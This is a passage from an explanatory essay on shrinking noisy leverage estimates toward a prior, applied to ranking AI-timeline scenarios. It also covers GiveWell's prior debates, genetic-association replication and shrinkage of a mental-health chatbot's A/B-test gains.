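If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change which scenario has the highest leverage. Multiplying every logarithm by the same B brings them closer together but keeps them in the same order. The choice of common value doesn't affect the order either, because changing it multiplies every adjusted leverage by the same amount.

But people rank scenarios by score, and the score also includes the probability. On the logarithmic scale, the adjusted score is

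log(probability) + B × y.

The probability keeps its full weight while the leverage estimate loses some of its own. A less likely scenario then needs a larger estimated advantage to come first. Without the correction, the advantage has to exceed the ratio of the two probabilities. With it, the advantage has to exceed

(ratio of the probabilities)^(1/B).

A 50% scenario is 2.5 times as likely as a 20% scenario. If B is 0.5, the estimated leverage of the 20% scenario must be more than 2.5² = 6.25 times that of the 50% scenario.

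| Shrinkage factor (B) | Genuine spread, if guesses are off by a factor of 3 | Advantage a 20% scenario needs over a 50% one | Advantage a 10% scenario needs | Advantage a 5% scenario needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6.25 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 39 | 625 | 10,000 |

The thresholds rise quickly. Someone who thinks that noise and genuine spread are about equal should ignore a 5% scenario unless its estimated leverage is more than a hundred times that of the 50% scenario. Its true leverage only needs to be ten times as high, but a true advantage of ten becomes as likely as not only when the estimated advantage reaches a hundred.

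As before, σ includes only the noise that scenarios don't share. If σ would equal τ with all the noise included, and the errors in two leverage estimates have a correlation of 0.5, leaving out the shared noise raises B from 0.5 to 0.67 and lowers the threshold for the 20% scenario from 6.25 to about 4.

A higher threshold prevents some mistakes and causes others. If guesses are typically off by a factor of 3, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 6.25 lowers the chance that a 20% scenario with equal leverage wrongly comes first from 28% to 12%. But if the 20% scenario has five times the leverage, so people should prepare for it, the chance that they miss it rises from 33% to 56%.

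Whether this trade is good depends on how often each case comes up, which the prior describes. The next table shows results with the true leverage of both scenarios drawn from the prior, guesses off by a factor of 3, and the threshold that matches each spread.

| Genuine spread | B | Threshold | Wrongly prepare for the 20% scenario, before → after | Wrongly prepare for the 50% scenario, before → after |
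|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.12 | about 2,000 | 26% → 0% | 2% → 6% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 14% → 6% | 8% → 14% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 8% → 6% | 7% → 8% |

With a small spread, the correction reduces the total share of wrong choices from 28% to 6%, because it leads people to ignore the leverage estimates and prepare for the likelier scenario. With a spread as large as the noise, the total falls only from 22% to 20%, but people now tend to err toward the likelier scenario. With a spread of 9, the correction barely matters.

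So shrinkage improves the choice of scenario mainly when the estimates contain little information. In other cases, its main benefit is a more accurate estimate of the chosen scenario's leverage, which helps a funder decide how much to spend, for example.

### Recalculating the DIAL shares

Nobody knows the right B for the DIAL multiples of 3, 1, 1 and one third, because nobody has published an estimate of how noisy they are. But readers can check how the result changes with B by raising each multiple to the power B before using the multiples to weight the periods' shares of decision importance.

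| B | The multiple of 3 becomes | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as published) | 3.0 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 35% | 26% | 21% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 28% | 27% | 21% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 21% | 26% | 21% | 32% |
| 0 (no weight on leverage) | 1.0 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |

At a B of 0.5, the period before 2029 is barely the largest. It is no longer the largest when B falls below about 0.46, meaning the noise exceeds the genuine spread by more than about 7%. The years 2029–2032 are the largest when B is between about 0.43 and 0.46, and the period after 2036 is the largest when B is lower than that. If the survey multiples are typically off by a factor of 3, the period before 2029 remains the largest only if true leverage typically differs between periods by a factor of at least 2.8.

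This crossing point is less meaningful than it looks, because which period is largest depends on where people draw the boundaries. The two middle periods have the same multiple, so it would be natural to merge them into one period from 2029 to 2036. The merged period has 45 points of decision importance and a multiple of 1, for a product of 45. The period before 2029 has 15 points and a multiple of 3, which also gives 45. The two periods then tie exactly on the published figures, and any shrinkage puts the merged period first.

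Counting by year gives the opposite answer. The period from mid-2026, when the post appeared, to the end of 2028 is about two and a half years, so its 15 points come to 6 per year, compared with 6.25 per year for 2029–2032. Even a multiple of 1.05 would put the earlier years ahead, and an estimate of 3 shrinks to less than that only if B is below about 0.04. Someone deciding what to do this year might reasonably care more about importance per year than about the total for an arbitrary period.

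Concrete decisions avoid this problem. In the example of the master's degree in public policy, skipping the degree is better if the years before 2029 have more than 1.2 times the leverage of the years that follow. An estimate of 3 shrinks to 1.2 when B is about 0.17. The advice against the degree therefore holds unless the noise is more than twice the genuine spread, even though the claim that the period before 2029 is the most important fails at a B of 0.46. At a B of 0.5, skipping the degree captures 71 points and taking it captures 63. At 0.25, the scores are 65 and 63, and a small change in any other assumption could reverse the advice.

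### When some estimates are noisier than others

If some estimates are noisier than others, each scenario has its own B, and shrinkage can change the order of the leverage estimates themselves.

Suppose the genuine spread is a factor of 3. One scenario has an estimate of 3 from careful work that is typically off by a factor of 1.5, so its B is 0.88. Another has an estimate of 6 from a quick guess that is typically off by a factor of 5, so its B is 0.32. The adjusted leverages are 2.6 and 1.8, so the carefully estimated scenario now ranks higher.

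B depends on the ratio of the noise in the estimates to the spread in true leverage. If one kind of scenario has estimates that are twice as noisy as another's on the logarithmic scale, but its true leverage also varies twice as much, both kinds should get the same B. People sometimes discount speculative scenarios simply for being uncertain, which is right only if the true leverage of those scenarios doesn't vary correspondingly more.

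GiveWell compares a new restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with an older one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. With BeerAdvocate's imaginary reviews added, the new restaurant would get 3.97 and the older one 4.70. But the order can depend on the strength of the prior. GiveWell believes that BeerAdvocate once added more imaginary reviews per beer, and that lesser-known beers with high ratings overtook mainstream ones when it reduced the number.

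GiveWell also considers extravagant claims, in which an action is said to be worth X and the error in that claim has a standard deviation of X. The formula then gives an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1), where X is in units of the prior's standard deviation. When X is above 1, a larger claim gets a smaller adjusted value.

The same thing happens with multiples, but more slowly. Suppose the true spread is a factor of 3, and leverage estimates of 3, 30 and 300 have typical errors of a factor of 3, 30 and 300 respectively. The adjusted leverages are 1.7, 1.4 and 1.2. So an estimate of 300 reached by multiplying several wild guesses can be weaker grounds for action than a more precise estimate of 3.

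When some estimates are noisier than others, the choice of common value also affects how scenarios compare. The estimate for a scenario that nobody has studied shrinks almost all the way to the common value, which is the center of the prior, while the estimate for a well-studied scenario barely moves. Centering the prior on 3 rather than 1 therefore raises every poorly studied scenario relative to the well-studied ones.

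### Typical leverage and average leverage

The adjusted leverage so far has been a median, meaning the true leverage is equally likely to be above or below it. But a score is an expected value, so it requires the average, which is higher because a few very large values pull it up.

After the adjustment, the logarithm of leverage follows a bell curve with an average of B × y and a variance of (1 − B) × τ². The average of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve is exp(average + half the variance), so

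expected leverage = exp(B × y + (1 − B) × τ²/2).

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the second term is the same for every scenario, so it doesn't affect the ranking and the thresholds above still hold exactly. If the noise differs, the second term is larger for noisier estimates and partly offsets the shrinkage. The next table shows what happens to an estimate of 3 when the genuine spread is a factor of 3.

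| Typical error in the estimate | B | Median leverage | Expected leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.88 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Factor of 3 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| So large that the estimate says nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

A worthless estimate shrinks to the prior's average of 1.8, not its median of 1. A scenario people know nothing about therefore has a higher expected leverage than one known to have a leverage of 1.5, because the average includes the possibility that the unknown scenario has a leverage of 10.

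The effect changes some of the earlier comparisons. The careful estimate of 3 and the rough estimate of 6 had medians of 2.6 and 1.8, but their expected leverages are 2.8 and 2.7, so the careful one is only slightly higher. The claims of 3, 30 and 300 have nearly equal expected leverages of 2.3, 2.4 and 2.2.

Shrinkage also changes how high an improbable scenario's leverage estimate must be for it to come first. Suppose the 50% scenario has an estimated leverage of 1, typically off by a factor of 2, and the 20% scenario's estimate is typically off by a factor of 5. The 20% scenario then needs an estimate of about 18 to come first if we compare medians, and about 8.4 if we compare expected leverage. If the 20% scenario is instead the well-studied one and the two error factors are swapped, it needs about 5 when we compare expected leverage.

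Expected leverage is the right quantity for someone who wants to do the most good on average, but it depends heavily on the prior's upper tail. If the true spread is a factor of 3, a scenario that nobody has studied has an expected leverage of 1.8. If the spread is a factor of 9, the expected leverage is 11, almost all of which comes from the small chance of a huge value. Few people have a firm view on how likely a leverage of 100 is. If a ranking depends on that probability, learning more about the poorly studied scenario is safer than trusting either figure.

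Studying a scenario further also reduces the noise in its estimate. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends giving the most scrutiny to the options that look best, trying to show that they are not that good, and penalizing any remaining uncertainty in the final choice. Suppose the first guess for a scenario was 3 and a second, independent guess is 2, with the noise on each equal to the genuine spread. The prior counts as a third guess of 1, so the adjusted median is the cube root of 3 × 2 × 1, which is 1.8. That is slightly higher than the 1.7 from the first guess alone, because the second guess strengthened the evidence by enough to outweigh its lowering of the average guess.

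### Estimating the prior from the estimates themselves

The formula needs τ, which nobody observes. One solution is to treat τ and the center of the prior as unknowns too, and learn them from the whole set of estimates. This is a hierarchical model, like the one that Rogard and colleagues used for their tree. The simplest version rests on a fact about variances. If the errors are independent of the true values, then

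variance of the estimates = τ² + σ².

The variance of the estimates is easy to calculate. Subtracting the noise leaves the genuine spread.

Another comment on the same post illustrates this with a choice among ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with a possibly noisy count of the coins inside. The first box is labeled 50, and that count is exact. The other nine are labeled 36, 37, 44, 45, 52, 53, 54, 56 and 60, and the error in each of those counts is the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The box labeled 60 looks best, but all nine contain 45 coins.

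A person who knows only the labels and the dice can still avoid the mistake. The nine noisy labels have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. That leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes, so B is 5/71.5 = 0.07. The nine labels average 48.6, so the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, which makes the box marked 50 the better choice. The adjusted figure is still too high, because the average of the nine labels happened to be above 45.

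The center of the prior can also depend partly on the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a hierarchical model, suggested by Smith and Winkler, that shrinks the estimates toward a weighted average of the center expected beforehand and the average estimate. Suppose people expected a typical leverage of 1, give or take a factor of 3, but three estimates average 2. If the noise in each estimate and the spread in true leverage are also factors of 3, the average estimate gets 60% of the weight, and the center moves to about 1.5.

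The two middle periods share a DIAL multiple, so there are only three separate figures: 3, 1 and one third. Their logarithms have a variance of 1.21, which is what errors of a factor of 3 would produce even if the true multiples were all equal. If the survey answers are typically off by that much, the estimate of B is zero, and the DIAL shares go back to 15%, 25%, 20% and 40%. If the answers are typically off by a factor of 2, B is 0.6 and the period before 2029 stays first.

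Neither answer is very reliable, because three figures are too few to estimate a variance well. The true variance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.33 to 48. With errors of a factor of 2, B could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. Even twenty independent estimates would leave the variance uncertain by about a third, and nobody has published that many for the leverage of AI scenarios.

In more elaborate models, the amount of shrinkage depends on more than the noise. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses such a model for the results of experiments. Its prior has one overall scale, τ, and a separate factor for each experiment that widens or narrows that experiment's prior. This gives the prior thicker tails than a bell curve, so the model can leave a large and precise result mostly unchanged while shrinking the others. For AI scenarios, this would allow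 for the possibility that one scenario really is exceptional. But each extra parameter needs data, and with three multiples the answer would depend almost entirely on the modeler's assumptions.

Shrinkage also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior being right. If four or more estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance, moving each one toward their average by a suitable amount reduces the total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. Individual estimates can still get worse, and this may well happen to the estimate for a truly exceptional scenario. The guarantee doesn't cover the DIAL multiples, because there are only three separate figures.

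## Whether a defensible prior exists

Nobody has measured the genuine spread (τ) or the noise (σ) for AI scenarios, so anyone who applies the correction has to guess both. People who choose charities by estimated impact have the same problem, and have argued since 2011 about whether a correction based on guesses is worth making.

### Karnofsky's case for an informal adjustment

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote its 2011 essay in reply to donors who relied on explicit formulas in which many of the inputs were guesses. These donors reasoned that they could take a rough estimate at face value because it was as likely to be too low as too high.

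Karnofsky objected that taking expected-value estimates at face value gives a wild guess the same weight as solid evidence. Suppose someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. On those estimates, they should let the child drown and give the $1,000 to research.

Karnofsky concluded that people should adjust such estimates toward a prior, but that they can rarely do it well with a formula. A prior needs a reference class, and it isn't clear which one to use. A donor to a deworming charity could start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and nobody knows any of those averages. Karnofsky thinks his intuition draws on many reference classes at once, and that he would lose accuracy by formalizing only the ones he can name. He admits that relying on intuition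 can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

Karnofsky also rejects two shortcuts. The first, used by people who say their prior is very weak, is to take rough estimates more or less literally. He replies that everyone has seen what some of their own actions achieved, which is enough for a broad prior, and that even a broad prior matters when the estimate is rougher still. The second is to multiply an optimistic estimate by a round number such as 10%. The right discount depends on the noise in the estimate, the strength of the prior and how far the estimate is from the prior, so a round number will match it only by luck.

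In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, also from 2011, Luke Muehlhauser was more confident, calling the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". One reader asked where the prior would come from, since the reader's own priors and estimates would come from the same process.

A comment by David Barry under Karnofsky's essay shows how much the choice of prior matters. Barry took an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, can save a life for about $100, and assumed that only the best 5% of them do that well. If the middle 95% of these charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one needs about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by only a factor of ten, a typical one needs about $260. Barry thought that the size of this spread was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which recommended different charities.

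### Chris Smith's objection

In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Chris Smith, a former GiveWell research analyst (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), agrees that the curse is real and thinks it should worry people who choose between very uncertain causes. He accepts that the Bayesian correction may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of how those projects turned out, but objects that people recommend it where no such records exist.

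He calls this a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that turns out to be more problematic than the original. Typically the solution would work if people had something they usually lack, in this case a prior.

People can make up a prior, but Chris Smith doubts that the resulting numbers mean much. He expects that atheists asked for the probability of an all-powerful god would give answers such as 10%, 1% and 0.001%, and that few could explain why they hadn't chosen a number twice as high. His own guess at the chance of whole-brain emulation in his lifetime went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before he settled on 1 in 1,000. The spread of true leverage has the same problem, since someone who estimates it as a factor of 3 would struggle to say why it isn't 1.5 or 9.

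He also doesn't think that people can get a prior by treating every possibility as equally likely. This works if you know a friend is at a coffee shop one block away but don't know in which direction. It is dangerous if you want to hand out a vitamin at three times the tested dose, and you assume a 50% chance that the benefits rise faster than the dose and a 50% chance that they rise more slowly. It would be better to ask someone who knows about vitamins.

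Chris Smith also thinks Karnofsky's position is inconsistent. Anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, so if Karnofsky can't do the calculation, perhaps his intuitions aren't priors. In that case he is recommending ordinary critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

This is only partly convincing. Karnofsky may not be able to draw his prior, but he can still learn things from the formula that he wouldn't learn from ordinary caution. For example, he should discount a noisy estimate more than a precise one, and raise estimates that are surprisingly low.

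Chris Smith recommends favoring options that look good under several different models, rather than using a formula. Insecticide-treated bed nets are his example. Randomized trials suggest that they reduce deaths, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and separate evidence supports each step by which the insecticide prevents mosquito bites. He also recommends learning more about the subject and funding projects with quick, measurable results, which show how far to trust a model. Only some of this advice carries over to AI timelines, because nobody can measure the leverage of a scenario that didn't happen.

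### What the replies to Chris Smith settled

Readers argued about the essay at length. One critic pointed out that the correction is mathematically proven, given the prior. People will disagree about the prior, but every method of reasoning rests on disputable assumptions, and a particular prior is as hard to attack as to defend.

The critic also asked Chris Smith for advice that would help someone choosing the best of many options but not someone evaluating options at random. Using several models and learning more would help both, so this advice doesn't address the optimizer's curse in particular. Chris Smith replied that such checks are worth much more effort where uncertainty is large. Another reader suggested that the more options people consider, the harder they should look for evidence against each one, and the critic accepted this more specific advice.

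The same reader explained that the mathematical proof doesn't address whether a prior is reasonable. It holds for any prior, even an absurd one, because the average it refers to is over the person's own beliefs. The reader's example used coins, and it works with these numbers. Someone has a coin that they know lands heads 65% of the time, and thirty others that are fair. They don't know the others are fair, so for each one they consider every frequency of heads equally likely. They flip each of the thirty coins three times and look for the coin most likely to land heads.

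A coin that lands heads three times out of three gets an adjusted estimate of 80%, which is higher than 65%. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the thirty fair coins will do this. So this person finds the best coin only about 2% of the time, and would do better by picking one of the 31 at random.

The critic answered that this person just did not know the coins were fair. That is true, and it illustrates Chris Smith's point that adjusted estimates will still disappoint people whose prior is wrong. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that a person's prior will generally be wider than the true distribution because it reflects their ignorance, so they will shrink their estimates too little and some of the curse will remain.

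In its own response, GiveWell said it had looked for a way to build an adjustment into its models and found nothing promising, so it relied on further scrutiny. For example, it asked its adviser David Roodman to independently reassess the evidence for deworming.

The most useful suggestion in the exchange was to test a conclusion against several priors. The table does this for the DIAL multiples and for the choice between a 50% and a 20% scenario, using spreads and errors that a reasonable person might assume.

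| Genuine spread (τ) | Typical error (σ) | B | Estimated advantage a 20% scenario needs over a 50% one | Does the period before 2029 have the largest DIAL share? | Is skipping the master's degree better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 36 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.12 | about 2,000 | No | No |
| 3 | 2 | 0.72 | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 6.25 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 2 | 0.91 | 2.7 | Yes | Yes |
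| 9 | 3 | 0.80 | 3.1 | Yes | Yes |

The advice to skip the degree holds in five of the six cases, so someone can act on it without settling the argument about priors. The claim that the period before 2029 matters most fails whenever the genuine spread is small. An estimated advantage of 3 puts the 20% scenario ahead in only one case, so someone who prepares for that scenario because of such an estimate is assuming that the spread is large and the guesses are fairly accurate.

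Counting the six rows as votes would be misleading, because whoever chose them could have added more rows with a small spread. According to another comment, the curse also applies to this kind of test. If people pick the option that looks best under the most priors, that option's count will tend to be too high.

Chris Smith is right that nobody can calculate a single definitive corrected value for the leverage of short timelines. But leaving a raw estimate uncorrected also assumes a prior, because it sets B to 1. That is correct only if the prior variance of true leverage is infinite or the estimate has no error, and nobody in the debate defended either assumption for guesses of this kind.

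### Guesses that are already adjusted

A better reason to leave an estimate alone is that the person who made it may have already shrunk it. Someone who thinks carefully about short timelines may find an argument for a leverage of 9, doubt it, and write down 3. If a reader then applies a B of 0.5, the 3 becomes 1.7, and the same doubt counts twice. This can change the decision. A 20% scenario with a leverage of 3 scores 0.6, more than the 0.5 for a 50% scenario with a leverage of 1. After the second adjustment, it scores only 0.35.

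The post *How much do you believe your results* distinguishes two meanings of "unbiased" that are easy to confuse. The first is that among scenarios with a true leverage of 3, the average guess is 3. The second is that among scenarios with a guess of 3, the average true leverage is 3. The optimizer's curse affects only guesses that are unbiased in the first sense but not the second.

tlevin's remark about the DIAL multiples, that the arguments for higher ratios seem about as good as the arguments for lower ones, is a claim of the second kind. It starts from the published multiple and asks where the truth might be. If tlevin is right, readers should leave the 3 as it is.

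This shouldn't be relied on completely, because tlevin has little confidence in the multiples and people who adjust a starting number tend to stay too close to it. A reader who thinks the 3 is equally likely to be fully adjusted or to need a B of 0.5 could use a B of 0.75, which lowers it to 2.3. The period before 2029 would still have the largest share, at 35%.

Averaging guesses that people have already adjusted can give too low an estimate. Suppose four people have independent evidence about short timelines, and each moves their raw guess halfway to 1 on the logarithmic scale. If their answers average 3, their raw guesses averaged 9. With four independent guesses, B should be 0.8 rather than 0.5, so the best estimate is 9^0.8 = 5.8. The survey's median might therefore be too low if the respondents were careful and knew different things. If they all relied on the same arguments, 3 would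 be right.

### How to tell raw guesses from adjusted ones

One way to tell whether an estimate already incorporates a prior is to ask where it came from. The output of a formula usually hasn't been combined with one. MacAskill and Taylor's table, for example, contains the results of their calculation, not adjusted toward their earlier beliefs.

Published estimates differ in whether they already include a discount for weak evidence. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Toby Ord of Giving What We Can wrote that his group already moved estimates informally toward its prior, and moved them further when the evidence was weak. It published the raw figures because it had computed no others. Karnofsky was not convinced, since the group's recommendations seemed to follow the order of the raw estimates. By contrast, according to titotal, GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 because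 the main evidence might not replicate. Shrinking that figure again as if it were raw would count much of the same doubt twice.

People can also check their guesses by comparing the spread of those guesses with the spread they believe the true values have. If true leverage typically differs by a factor of 3 and the noise is equally large, raw guesses will typically differ by a factor of 4.7 and properly adjusted ones by a factor of only 2.2. If someone's guesses vary more than they believe true leverage does, they haven't adjusted them enough.

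The best way to test whether high guesses have already been adjusted is to analyze the same scenarios again, more closely and independently. The second analysis should raise the guesses as often as it lowers them if they were adjusted, and usually lower them if they weren't. Suppose that scenarios with a first guess of 9 average 3 after a careful second analysis by people who haven't seen the first guess. On the logarithmic scale, 3 is half as far from 1 as 9 is, so a B of about 0.5 was right for the first guesses. If the second analysis averages 9, the right B was 1.

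Karnofsky reports that the more GiveWell looked into a charity's cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found, which suggests that those estimates were raw. Nobody has published a similar comparison of earlier and later estimates for AI scenarios, although anyone who keeps their old leverage guesses could make one.

### Corrections that do harm

Shrinking with the wrong prior can be worse than not shrinking. Researchers at Meta showed this in simulations for *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They generated true effects for thousands of simulated experiments, added noise, and kept those that passed a significance test. When their prior matched the distribution of true effects, ordinary shrinkage removed the bias in the selected estimates.

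They then kept the prior centered on zero while raising the average true effect. As the average rose, ordinary shrinkage increasingly pulled the winners down too far, while the uncorrected estimates became more accurate. In another test, they drew the true effects from a distribution with longer tails than a bell curve. With the longest tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction.

For leverage, the danger is missing an exceptional scenario. If a scenario has a leverage of 30, and someone assumes a prior spread of a factor of 1.5 and estimation errors of a factor of 3, even an accurate estimate of 30 shrinks to 1.5.

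The Meta researchers' hybrid method shrinks extreme estimates less than ordinary shrinkage does. If the spread and the noise are both a factor of 3, it would turn an estimate of 100 into 44 instead of 10. It would turn an estimate of 3 into 1.4, slightly below the 1.7 from ordinary shrinkage. The method beat uncorrected estimates in both tests.

Shrinking extreme estimates less than the ordinary formula does suits experiments, because researchers can measure how noisy each one is, so a result far outside the noise is probably real. Nobody knows how noisy a leverage estimate is, so an estimate of 100 might mean that the scenario is exceptional or that somebody made an exceptionally large mistake. If large mistakes are more common than exceptional scenarios, people should shrink extreme leverage estimates more than the ordinary formula does.

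Another mistake is to subtract the average past disappointment from every new estimate. *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2022), a preliminary paper, shows that this overcorrects. In its example, an entrepreneur considers projects that cost 0.4 and bring in revenue between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The estimate of a project's revenue is either exactly right or a random number between 0 and 1.

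Suppose each happens half the time. The entrepreneur first launches every project with an estimate above 0.4. These estimates average 0.7, but the revenues average only 0.6. The entrepreneur concludes that estimates are 0.1 too high, subtracts 0.1 from each new one, and so launches only projects with an estimate above 0.5. These projects have a larger average gap, 0.125, because their estimates are higher. The entrepreneur then subtracts more, and after repeated adjustments the cutoff settles at 0.53.

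A Bayesian would use a cutoff of 0.3. The average project brings in 0.5, so when an estimate is low, the true revenue is probably higher. The Bayesian raises low estimates and lowers high ones, while the entrepreneur lowers them all. Taking estimates at face value earns about 2% less profit than the Bayesian's method, and the entrepreneur's correction earns about 11% less.

People who rank scenarios can make a similar mistake if they discount only the winner. Suppose two equally likely scenarios have leverage estimates of 3 and 2, both typically off by a factor of 3. When two such scenarios have the same true leverage, the higher estimate is typically 1.9 times too high. Someone who divides the 3 by 1.9 gets 1.6 and switches to the scenario with an estimate of 2. Shrinking both estimates would instead give 1.7 and 1.4, which keeps them in order.

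### Which value to shrink toward

So far, every scenario has had the same prior, centered on a leverage of 1. For work against takeover, the priors should differ because the scenarios differ in takeover risk. Someone who expects to remove the same fraction of the risk in any scenario should center each prior on a leverage proportional to that scenario's risk.

If takeover risk differs between rapid and slow AI progress by the same ratio as the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of catastrophe risk, the prior for the rapid scenario would have its center at 5, with the slow scenario's at 1. A scenario's adjusted leverage is then

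center^(1 − B) × estimate^B.

When the centers differ, the choice of center can change the ranking even if all the estimates are equally noisy. In the next table's example, slow progress has a probability of 50% and a leverage of 1, and rapid progress has a probability of 20%. The middle row uses the geometric mean of 1 and 5 as a compromise.

| Center for the rapid scenario | An estimate of 3 becomes (B = 0.5) | Estimate needed to come first (B = 0.5) | Estimate needed to come first (B = 0.25) |
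|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal leverage) | 1.7 | 6.25 | 39 |
| 2.2 (compromise) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 (proportional to risk) | 3.9 | 1.25 | 0.31 |

The noisier the estimates are, the more the decision depends on the center they are shrunk toward. At a B of 0.25, someone who shrinks toward equal leverage will almost never prepare for rapid progress, and someone who shrinks toward risk will almost always do so, whatever the estimate. When estimates are very rough, people should spend their time arguing about the center instead of the estimate.

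For takeover work, neither equal leverage nor leverage proportional to risk seems right as the center of a prior. With rapid progress, people may have time to remove only a smaller fraction of the risk. Leverage also can't keep rising in proportion to risk. If a given effort shifts the odds of takeover by a fixed percentage, then for small shifts the reduction in risk is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of takeover. This product is 4.6 times as high at a risk of 10% as at 2%, close to the fivefold rise in risk. But it is the same at 90% as at 10%, and at 99% it is only about a ninth as high. Someone who thinks takeover is nearly certain in short timelines therefore has no reason to center their prior for those timelines on high leverage. Equal leverage is a more natural center for trajectory work, which depends little on small differences in takeover risk.

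Basing the prior's center on risk also counts the risk twice if the estimate already includes it. If someone guessed a leverage of 3 for rapid progress because the risk there is higher, a reader who shrinks the 3 toward 5 for the same reason counts that risk again. The reader needs to know why the estimate is high before choosing a center.

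## Evidence from fields where the winner's true value can be checked

Nobody will ever measure the true leverage of an AI scenario, so people can't check whether shrinking an estimate made it more accurate. Geneticists, app developers and others who pick winners from noisy estimates can sometimes measure the winner again, or test their methods on simulated data with known true values. Their results give some idea of how much estimates overstate the winner's value and when a correction removes the overstatement.

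### Genetic associations

A genome-wide association study tests around a million genetic variants for a link with a trait such as height, and reports the few that pass a very strict statistical threshold. Noise helps some variants pass, so the reported effects are too large on average. Researchers then usually measure the effects of the reported variants again in a new group of people.

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, found 332 papers of this kind, 100 of which gave enough information to check. These had retested 1,652 separate places in the genome. Palmer and Pe'er calculated how many of these places should pass a significance test the second time, first using the effects as reported and then correcting them for the selection.

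| Test in the second group | Predicted from the reported effects | Predicted after correction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% threshold | 90.7% | 53.8% | 48.0% |
| Stricter threshold, allowing for the number of retests in each paper | 74.8% | 36.9% | 31.4% |

On the ordinary test, the correction cut the prediction error from 43 percentage points to 6. The remaining gap was too large to be chance, and Palmer and Pe'er traced it to two causes. Many papers gave only the maximum number of people in the second group, although data on some variants were missing for many of those people, so the second measurement was noisier than it looked. Also, 13 papers reported variants that were found in people of one ancestry and retested in people of another.

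The other 39 papers had neither problem. The corrected prediction for them was that 458 of 707 places would pass, and 457 did. When Palmer and Pe'er repeated the calculation for the same papers using the maximum group sizes, which understate the noise, the prediction no longer fitted.

These figures are success rates, so they don't show how much the effects shrank. *The projack* describes one study that measured this. It compared 1,350 people who had psoriasis with 1,400 who did not, and the researchers later measured ten of the strongest variants again in 5,000 people with the disease and 5,000 without. All ten effects were smaller the second time, but the largest shrank comparatively little. This is consistent with Palmer and Pe'er's observation that effects that only just pass the test tend to be the most inflated.

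According to *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies*, corrections that use only a study's published summary figures tend to shrink effect estimates too much, especially when the sample is small.

Geneticists also separate two ways in which selection inflates estimated effects, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains. Ranking bias comes from looking at the top of a list, and selection bias comes from reporting only what passes a threshold. Leverage estimates probably have both, since some scenarios get onto the list only because someone claimed high leverage for them.

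### Eight rounds of changes to a chatbot

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how they improved its prompt, the written instructions for how it should behave. In each round, AI agents looked for recurring failures in past conversations and proposed new versions of the prompt. The company randomly assigned users to the current prompt or to one of up to three new ones for about 48 hours. It then adopted the version that most increased next-day retention, the share of users who came back the next day, provided it passed safety checks.

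Seven of the eight rounds produced a winner. The winners' measured gains compound to a total improvement of 29.4%, but the company chose each winner because its measured gain was the highest. Only two of the seven gains were statistically convincing on their own.

Zhu and colleagues corrected the gains with the same kind of shrinkage that Smith and Winkler proposed, estimating the prior from all 19 candidate versions, including the losers. The average candidate improved retention by 1.02%, and the true gains had an estimated spread of 1.88 points. The typical measurement noise was larger, at 3.05 points, so the correction removed more than half of each winner's distance from the average gain.

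| Round (noisiest measurement first) | Noise (points) | Shrinkage factor (B) | Measured gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.12 | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.15 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 3.1 | 0.27 | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.32 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.37 | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.38 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 2.2 | 0.43 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| All rounds compounded | | | 29.4% | 13.2% |

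The winner from round 1 had the second-highest measured gain but only the fourth-highest corrected gain, because its measurement was the noisiest.

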